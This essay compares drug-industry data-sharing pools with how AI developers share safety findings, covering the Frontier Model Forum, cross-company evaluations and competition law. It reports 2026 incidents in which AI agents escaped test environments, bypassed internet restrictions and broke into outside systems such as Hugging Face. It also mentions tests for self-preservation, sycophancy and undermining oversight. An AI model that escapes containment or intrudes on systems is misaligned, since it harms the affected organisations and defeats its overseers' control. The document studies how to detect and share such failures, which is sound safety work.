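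BioCelerate's experience is less encouraging. In August 2018, only months after the launch, Graziano told Ross that members were starting to overcome their reluctance. He had once avoided such groups himself because he thought his own approach was better than everyone else's. He also said that many other TransCelerate companies were interested in joining, but few did, so any snowball effect was small.

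Past cooperation didn't solve the problem in eTRANSAFE either. At least seven of its companies had been in eTOX (Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Janssen, Novartis, Roche, Sanofi and Servier), and at least five others, including AbbVie and Eisai, had not. The 91% covers all the companies together, so it doesn't show whether the newcomers held back more than the rest. Companies didn't need to have worked together in eTOX to start a pool. Four of BioCelerate's six founders had never belonged to it, though all six knew each other from TransCelerate.

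### How eTRANSAFE's members explained the problem

Sarntivijai and colleagues describe a sharing consortium as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a company's risk is proportional to how much data it shares, so each member does best by sharing as little as possible. Unlike the thirteen firms in the earlier example, which each either shared one study or withheld it, a company here chooses how much to share. Each extra study adds to its risk without increasing what it receives from the others.

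This prediction is only half right for eTRANSAFE. By the end, its companies had contributed almost 10,000 studies, far more than the minimum they could have given. But at least until the project's midpoint, they withheld permission for other members to read them. Risk probably depends more on which records a company shares than on how many. Sharing even one structure from an active project is harmful, though sharing data from a thousand control groups may not be. If so, a member does best by contributing a lot of harmless data and very little else.

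Sarntivijai and colleagues cite UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from volunteers, as evidence that large-scale sharing can benefit everyone. The comparison is weak because the volunteers aren't competing with each other.

Their practical advice is better. They recommend agreeing approval once with senior managers, similar to Bayer's general permission in eTOX. They also recommend that the partners decide how members may use and share the data before any data arrive. One drawback of deciding this early is that people think of new uses later, so Sarntivijai and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing the rules for preparing the data, including the terms of use.

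Companies also want a not-for-profit host that at least some of the partners already know. The host can earn more of their trust by improving the data, for instance by correcting errors or finding something new in them.

These measures reduce the cost or risk of sharing, but they don't make a company's access depend on what it contributes. In the earlier example, if the cost of sharing a study fell from 4 units to 1, a firm would still save 1 unit by withholding it. The paper appeared in 2022, about a year before eTRANSAFE ended, and the project's final accounts don't show whether members could read a larger share of the studies by the time it ended.

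Companies have a stronger incentive to contribute when only contributors get something back. Briggs and colleagues explain that very few companies had turned their archives into searchable databases on their own, because of the time and money required. A company that sent its results to eTOX could search them in standard terms alongside everyone else's. It got this benefit even if it hid its compounds' structures, so eTOX rewarded depositing results more than disclosing compounds. MELLODDY's private heads created a similar incentive.

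### Uneven and low-value contributions

Contributions to eTOX were uneven, but slow legal clearance could explain much of that, so it is weak evidence of deliberate free-riding.

Low-value contributions are harder to identify. Briggs and colleagues found in their 2014 analysis that 66% of the studies shorter than 20 days either did not fully follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) or came without information about their quality, while 77% of those lasting 20 to 35 days followed it. This difference is weak evidence that companies donated their least valuable work, because early dose-finding studies don't have to follow GLP. The project had deliberately started with routine studies of this kind because they matter for choosing doses and the archives held many of them. Toxicologists can still learn from a rough early study that they should check the liver.

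BioCelerate has not published what each member contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether any member met the yearly minimum by sharing compounds of little interest to the others. MELLODDY's masks prevented even the members from measuring each other's contributions.

Since 2014 the drug industry has been committed to sharing anonymised patient data from clinical trials on request. Barrett cites two studies that put actual sharing within two years at 15% or less. Some of the delay came from companies that had no procedures for requests or excluded trials with continuing follow-up or regulatory work, so it wasn't all evasion. But a researcher who asks for data usually has none to withhold in return, so a company loses little by being slow.

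Sarntivijai and colleagues don't name any member that gave too little or mention an expulsion. Either could still have happened, because a consortium that hopes to work with the same companies again has good reason to settle such disputes privately. In MELLODDY, an expulsion would also have weakened the masking, which relied on a fixed membership.

### Who wrote the record

Most of these accounts come from people who built or used the pools. Employees of Lhasa, Bayer and Novartis helped write the main papers on eTOX, and much of what outsiders know about BioCelerate's terms comes from Graziano. These people know the projects best, but they had an interest in making them look successful. Admissions that go against that interest, such as the 91% figure, are therefore some of the more credible evidence.

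None of the cases has a comparison group. Nobody followed similar companies outside eTOX to see what they shared privately, or whether they abandoned more compounds after repeating a rival's mistake. The six pools aren't independent either. Bayer, Janssen, Novartis and Servier took part in at least three of them, and IMI or its successor helped fund four. Companies that discussed a pool and failed to agree would usually have had no results to publish, so the documented cases probably make sharing look easier than it is.

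Some of the missing evidence may still exist in eTOX's monthly tracking sheets. With company names removed, the sheets could show whether members gave more after others had contributed, or whether their legal departments just worked at different speeds.

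## What AI developers share with one another about safety

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have had a formal agreement to share safety information since March 2025. They signed it as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit launched in July 2023. The Forum works on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member.

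### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the members could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Flaws in a model | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), other inputs designed to mislead it, tampering with its training data |
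| Threats to a model | People trying to gain unauthorised access, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

Companies probably lose little by sharing the first two kinds of information, because someone who gets around one company's safeguards may well try the same method on the others. The third kind is more sensitive, because a company that reports a dangerous new capability also tells its rivals how far its models have advanced.

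The Forum's examples are mostly about people who attack or misuse models. None describes a model that breaks out of a test on its own, as several did in 2026, though the agreement could cover such a case because "model autonomy" is on the list.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive in nine ways, all limited to safety and security, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company can use a rival's report to design tests for its own models or to create training data that fixes a known safety gap, but not just to improve its product. This limit is hard to police because outsiders can't see how a company's engineers use the information, and because a safety fix can also improve the product, since customers prefer a model that resists attack.

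The Frontier Model Forum runs the channel itself, and its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. But the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum's public descriptions also leave open whether its staff can read what members send, whether recipients learn which company sent the information, and whether members have to contribute information to receive what others send.

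The same commenter sees an advantage in a private channel because a company's lawyers and press officers might let its researchers tell other labs about work they would not approve for publication.

The Forum has published only a brief account of what members have exchanged. In February 2026 it reported that they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", without describing any. The Forum does not give the number of reports exchanged, so readers cannot tell whether members use the channel often or hardly at all. By contrast, the number of studies eTOX held is public.

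The business blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that train models on the output of American ones. If this second-hand account is right, the three companies were cooperating against competitors who were copying their products. We could infer little from that about whether they also share findings that embarrass them.

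In June 2026, more than a year after the members signed the agreement, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that companies still needed clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum was also still working to extend the agreement to other frontier AI companies.

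### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first joint evaluation of its kind.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Both companies temporarily relaxed some of their models' external safeguards so the testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved.

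*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, a finding that is more credible because it favours a competitor. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when asked to help with misuse, and both companies' models were prone to flattery, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports.

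Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI revealed much, because customers could already use all six models tested. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out but too late for Anthropic to test it, so the OpenAI models in the published findings were no longer its newest.

A company that lets a rival test its model has less control over which flaws the rival learns about than it has under the Forum's agreement, where each company chooses what to report. Publishing the findings also made them available to every other developer, including those outside the Forum.

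In September 2026 Musk proposed that competing labs test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would catch problems earlier but also show a competitor what a company was about to launch.

### How quickly news of the 2026 incidents spread

In 2026, several companies' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) accessed outside computer systems without permission. The dates of these incidents give some idea of how quickly failures become known.

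The dates for the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers the Anthropic case, and Fladgate covers the Australian one. The dates for OpenAI's training run come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A dash means these accounts give no date.

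| What the agents reached | When | Developer found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, of the attack; later in July, of OpenAI's role |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June | — | 23 September |
| An outside chatbot, during training (OpenAI) | 20 September | Apparently within hours | By 25 September |

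Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even with a sharing agreement, companies can't warn one another about a problem until somebody has noticed it.

About three months passed between the intrusion in the Australian Medicare case and its disclosure, and Anthropic's earliest breach may have gone unreported for longer. The developers may not have noticed anything for part of that time. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the Medicare case, and it is not clear when OpenAI told his government.

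None of these accounts gives a date when a developer told its competitors. Developers may still have done so, because a warning sent through the Forum would be confidential. Competitors could have learned the details of the Hugging Face attack by 26 August at the latest, about six weeks after it happened. On that day OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published their findings, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

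Some disclosures came from outside testers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute said it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute, a government body, tests models from several developers, so it could compare the two companies' models directly.

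A private contractor can be in the same position. Meta and Google each disclosed tests run by the same firm, Irregular. Such a firm may see a problem at two clients when each client knows only about its own tests. The confidentiality terms in its contracts determine whether it can warn one client about what happened at the other.

Developers would also have to decide which incidents are worth reporting. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Rivals could do little with that many raw reports, and Meserole argues that sharing channels should favour useful signals over volume. But under that approach, the company that made the mistake would usually decide whether its rivals needed to hear about it.

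### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed permanent access to AI companies for outside evaluators, common safety standards among developers, and coordination between governments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will give outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

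Amodei wants these evaluators to check a company's safety measures, which doesn't by itself share information with other companies. An organisation with evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI could pass general lessons from one to the other, but only if both companies allowed it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, and have an outsider assess its safety practices. The team and the outside assessor report to a committee of the company's board, so their findings need not reach any other developer.

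The accord says the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which they could do without telling each other about particular failures. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials later met the companies to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of the reported deadlines concerns sharing between companies.

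The meetings could still matter, because developers worry that cooperating on safety might break competition law. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit that accuses them of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly.

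The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's line about regular meetings might in effect serve as the waiver. This seems optimistic, since a voluntary accord doesn't change the law a court would apply. The lawsuit may threaten information sharing less than it appears to, because it concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, and a company that tells a rival about a security flaw has not agreed to limit what either of them sells.

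Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it is modelled on a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

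Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their AI safety body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese summary of that article, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would write rules for how developers report safety incidents and accredit auditors. The summary does not specify whether other developers would see the reports. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta.

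### Reports to governments

Developers already share some information with governments. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Meserole says many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the US government. These channels are bilateral, so they exclude a company's rivals.

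Laws that require companies to report incidents don't ensure that other developers learn from them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Officials in California said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

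GovAI, a research organisation, wants governments to make companies report near misses as well, and to make sure other developers learn from them. The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. It argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, or if taking part in an exchange could trigger a duty to report. GovAI's proposal partly addresses this concern with a trial of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The Forum's case would be stronger if it published enough to show that its members do share near misses voluntarily.

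Some governments want to exchange reports of AI incidents internationally. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He pointed out that governments and businesses also see serious failures when they use AI models, so reports need not come only from developers. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that participation could be voluntary.

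Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. It explicitly mentions sharing information about serious incidents "between AI companies", but the signatories only recognise the value of doing this and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They commit more firmly to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to creating a public repository for them.

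Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were the only Forum members listed as signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed but still could.

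## Which of the drug industry's terms would work for AI safety findings

No detailed comparison between drug-data pools and AI developers seems to have entered the 2026 debate about cooperation on AI safety, so the judgements below are inferences from the drug cases, and nobody has tested them on AI companies. Companies and officials in that debate pointed to other industries. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the US Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to companies that warn each other about cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. *AI and the future of pharmaceutical research* (2021) discusses eTOX, but in connection with data for drug research.

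The best argument for the comparison is that companies in both industries learn from expensive failures but keep them private, so competitors may repeat them. The drug pools show that such companies will share much of their data if they can withhold the parts they most fear losing.

The best argument against pooling AI safety findings is that safety may be more central to competition in AI than it is in drugs. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, relays an argument that developers cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A developer that learns how to keep an agent within its instructions makes its product both safer and more useful. This objection is strong for research on controlling models but much weaker for mistakes such as a badly configured network, since customers don't pay for fixes to those.

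### The host and the levels of access

A not-for-profit host would still be useful for AI warnings, but it would need staff who can read a report at night and reach the right engineers, whereas Lhasa could release eTOX data in scheduled batches. The host would also hold descriptions of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, which makes Barrett's worry about hackers more serious. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate, but it has published too little about what it has handled for outsiders to judge its record the way drug companies could judge Lhasa's.

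A government could be the host instead. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Developers may hesitate to tell a government about their own mistakes if it can investigate them, so a government host is probably better suited to flaws in other people's software.

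Graded access would also work for AI, and *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends something similar, in which some information is public and "trusted actors" get more detail. The grades in eTOX protected a record's owner from its competitors, but in AI they would also have to protect the public from dangerous methods, which is a reason not to let the owner alone choose the grade. A company might publish an impressive attack to get attention, or hide an embarrassing mistake that would be harmless to disclose. The members could agree on a default grade for each kind of finding and require a reason for any exception.

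### Ownership and approval in advance

Contributors can keep ownership of files, such as test prompts or an agent's logs, and ask for them back. For warnings, a limit on use works better than ownership, because a company can't return the knowledge that a common network tool has a fault, and it has to be free to fix its own systems without asking permission. The Forum's members already have such a limit in their rule that information is for safety and security only.

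Advance approval is probably the most useful term. The eTOX companies lost years by seeking permission for one compound or report at a time, and AI developers could easily do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks for sharing information with peers and governments, because the company promised only that it "may" or would "aim to" share. That wording is little help to an employee who finds a fault and needs to warn others quickly. A standing approval would list the kinds of incident it covers, name the people who can send the first warning, and set a time limit.

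A Senate bill from September 2026 would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The reports would go to the Defense Department, not to competitors, but a company that has to prepare one could send a shorter version to other developers with little extra work.

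### Formats, public money and rewards

A first warning needs to cover only what happened, in what kind of system, how to check for the same problem, and whether the danger continues, so its format can be simpler than SEND. A fuller format would be worth the effort for minor incidents, which may number in the tens of thousands, because researchers could then count how often agents exceed their limits. The developers would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise their totals would be as misleading as the FDA and BioCelerate's lung findings were before anyone matched the terms.

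*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that companies could contribute different kinds of expertise. A company with long experience of red-teaming (staged attacks on a model) could help others design outside tests, while another could share its methods for preventing misuse. A format built only for incidents would leave out both kinds of contribution.

Public funding matters less for AI, because the leading developers can afford to build their own database and the main drawbacks of sharing are legal and competitive. Public money could still make the host more independent. A host that relies on a few members for its whole budget would find it hard to complain about one of them, or to send warnings to companies that pay nothing. eTOX released only a small sample of its data to the public, so a government should settle the terms of publication before it pays for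 an AI pool.

A regulator's reward could be a strong incentive, but AI developers don't yet have one comparable to PSTC's. The equivalent would be an agency or auditor that accepts a shared test as evidence that a developer can contain its agents, so that each company needn't design and defend its own. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, could create demand for such a test. It would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But a duty to report doesn't reward companies for sharing with rivals, and a company that has just reported to the government may feel it has done enough.

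### Tests and trained models

Tests carry over to AI safety better than anything else drug companies pool. PSTC's members could check a kidney marker without knowing which compound had damaged the kidney. Similarly, a developer could distribute a script that tries to reach the internet from inside a supposedly closed environment, without saying what its own agents did when they got out. Other developers would run the script on their own machines. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing also avoids blind spots peculiar to one company.

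A developer may train a model on a shared AI test, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then pass it without being any safer. Kidney tests don't have this weakness, and neither does the internet script, which tests the environment rather than the model.

Joint training like MELLODDY's is useful only where companies have many similar examples. Even with millions of measurements, MELLODDY's typical gains were small. Developers may well have enough attempted jailbreaks to train a shared filter against them, but they are unlikely to have thousands of containment failures. An engineer who has to repair a network also needs an explanation more than a predicted risk.

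### One incident sorted into eTOX's four classes

In an invented incident, a developer discovers on a Monday that a contractor mistakenly left a test environment connected to the live internet for three weeks. The agents, which run on an unreleased model, were supposed to attack imaginary companies, but one of them broke into a real company's server through a previously unknown software flaw. Lau and colleagues report that something similar happened to Anthropic, which attributed its case to a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner.

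| eTOX class | What belongs there | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The mistake and its dates, a script that checks for it, the number of outside organisations the agents reached | Anyone who tests agents could have the same fault |
| Non-confidential (members) | The contractor, the tools it used, why nobody noticed, what to look for in the logs | Members may use the same contractor or tools |
| Confidential (broker) | Full logs, and the server's flaw until somebody fixes it | Investigators may need them, but attackers could use them |
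| Private | The model itself, its training methods and test scores, its release date, any data taken from the server | Nobody needs these to find or fix the fault |

The contractor's name is the hardest item to classify, because the contractor will probably object and may not be at fault. Members should still get the name immediately, since the same contractor may have set up their environments too. Each member should then decide for itself whether to keep using the contractor, because a joint decision to drop it could break competition law.

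eTOX's classes have no place for the company whose server the agent entered, which is not a member but needs to know first. It also needs the part of the logs that the table gives to the broker. Nobody outside eTOX was in danger while a report waited for clearance, so the drug companies didn't have to plan for this. An AI agreement would need a rule that the developer warns the affected company, and whoever maintains the flawed software, before it classifies anything.

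The logs could also show how quickly the agent broke in, and rivals could learn something about an unreleased model from that. The developer can leave the speed out of the members' version, because members don't need it to check their networks. In some incidents, though, a useful warning would have to include the speed, for example if agents can now get through a defence that every developer relies on. The developer would then have to reveal something about its progress, or ask the broker to advise everyone to strengthen that defence without explaining why.

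eTOX's private class would let the developer bury the whole incident, so the members should agree that the fault and the script go to everyone within, say, a day. The owner could classify the rest more slowly. The server's flaw should become public automatically once users have had time to install the repair, because owners who have to remember to release something often won't.

### Days instead of years

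eTOX's slow start was a nuisance for the model builders, but the rat studies were as informative at the end of the delay as at the beginning. If five other developers have the same faulty test environment, each day of delay adds five company-days on which agents could reach the internet, and a month of legal review adds about 150.

Quick warnings will sometimes be wrong. The developer may blame its contractor and discover days later that one of its own engineers had changed the setting. That error would do little harm if the other developers had only run a script, but a lot if they had stopped a training run or dismissed the contractor. Developers should therefore request only easy checks in a first warning, and send corrections to everyone who received it.

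Some AI findings don't need to be shared quickly. A result about which training methods make models flatter their users might stay useful for a year or more, though it could go out of date sooner than a rat study as new models come out. Developers could put such results in a slow, carefully checked archive like eTOX's. Warnings should have a separate approval process so that the archive's checks don't delay them.

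### Findings that show how to cause harm

Animal results can be useful even if the company sharing them withholds the compound's structure. Withholding details works less well for a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, because other developers would learn only that such a prompt exists. But if the prompt is shared, every developer that receives it could leak it.

If each company that holds the prompt has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six companies and 33% with twenty. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows with membership whatever the true figure is. A leaked drug structure mostly harms its owner, who chose to share it, but a leaked prompt could harm people who were never asked. The contributor's consent therefore isn't enough to justify sharing a prompt widely.

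The broker could instead run the prompt against each member's model and tell each company only whether its own model had failed. This is fairly easy for released models, which customers can already use. A company whose model fails would usually need to see the prompt to fix the problem, so there would still be copies of the prompt, but fewer of them.

### Anonymity among a few companies

A White House official said in March 2026 that America had "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). In a pool of five, a company that receives an anonymous report knows it came from one of four others, compared with one of twelve in eTOX. A detail about the contractor or the model might identify the sender. The pool shouldn't promise contributors anonymity it can't provide. It would have to protect them by limiting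 what recipients may do with a report, and through the kind of legal protection for candid reporting that GovAI has proposed.

A small membership also has advantages. Five companies need only ten agreements to cover every pair, far fewer than in eTOX. Felstead argues that direct relationships between developers allow deeper collaboration than an intermediary does. And if reports name their senders, members will soon notice a company that never sends any, which makes free-riding harder.

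### Whether warnings would reach outsiders

Drug companies built their pools mainly to improve their own predictions, and most of the data stayed with them, though *AI and the future of pharmaceutical research* argues that even a small step towards openness helps. The pools give little reason to expect that AI developers would warn anyone outside their group, but they are also weak evidence that developers wouldn't, because secrecy about an abandoned compound rarely puts an outsider in immediate danger.

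AI warnings could matter a great deal to outsiders, because smaller developers also test agents and an agent could enter any company's servers next. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face warned the public before OpenAI did.

PSTC is a better precedent than eTOX on this point, because any drug company may use a marker that a regulator has accepted, whether or not that company contributed. AI developers could likewise publish their safety checks while keeping the underlying incidents confidential. They would need to agree on this at the start, because if they wait until an incident occurs, publishing each check will require the consent of a company with a reason to refuse.

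### What American competition law allows

American law doesn't forbid competitors to exchange information. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually judge an exchange by its effect on competition, under the "rule of reason". Exchanging current prices or production plans is especially risky because companies can use the information to compete less.

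Using a neutral host doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels knew their competitors were also giving the software current, non-public data on prices and occupancy. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas in 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Reports of faulty test environments are very different from room rates, but a broker that also collected release dates would be taking a real legal risk.

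In the closest official guidance, a 2014 statement on cyberattacks, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq treats sharing AI incident reports and model vulnerabilities as similar to this, and sharing information about capabilities, training investment and release timing as closer to the legal limit. The invented incident fits this division fairly well, because most of what the developer would tell the public and the members is technical, and most of what could raise antitrust concerns is in the private class.

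Companies lack more general guidance. Until December 2024, the two agencies said in their guidelines that they would not challenge collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the affected market. The Biden administration then withdrew the guidelines, and in February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new ones, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. aicentral reports that the agencies had still not issued new guidelines after comments closed in May. The 20% threshold wouldn't have helped the leading AI developers much, because if five companies divided a market equally, any two would together hold 40%.

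Woodward said in September 2026 that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He spoke only five days after Amodei called for an antitrust waiver, so we can't infer much from the lack of requests. Lehane said that OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver.

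Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. The invented incident would probably qualify as a loss of control.

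Supporters of an exemption can argue, as Felstead does, that fear of the law stops companies from sharing even when sharing is legal. Agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the AI subscribers already suing four developers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. But several wanted guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department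 tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described.

A review letter seems sufficient for warnings like those in the invented incident. The developers could describe what goes into each class, who can read it and what they have agreed never to exchange. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but according to Mondaq, courts may find agency guidance persuasive. A letter about warnings wouldn't cover an agreement to slow development, which is much harder to defend because it limits what the companies produce.

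### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Concerted practices are a broad category. Mayer Brown reports, in a discussion of pricing software, that regulators can pursue an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. The European Commission's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, include a chapter on information exchange.

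Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't hinder companies' entry into the market or expansion. By that reasoning, a pool that gave its safety fixes only to the largest developers would be harder to defend than one that published them. Developers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to share the checks with outsiders.

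European officials have given them less encouragement than Woodward did. The EU's top antitrust enforcer said in September that competition in AI reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* reports that a Commission technology spokesman said he knew of no approach from Anthropic about slowing development, and that the Commission wouldn't hold bilateral talks of that kind anyway. He did not address exchanges of warnings, which the Commission might treat differently.

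Huijts also points out that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before a model reaches the market. A developer with a wrongly connected test environment might therefore have no duty under the Act to report it, so other developers in Europe would depend on a voluntary warning.
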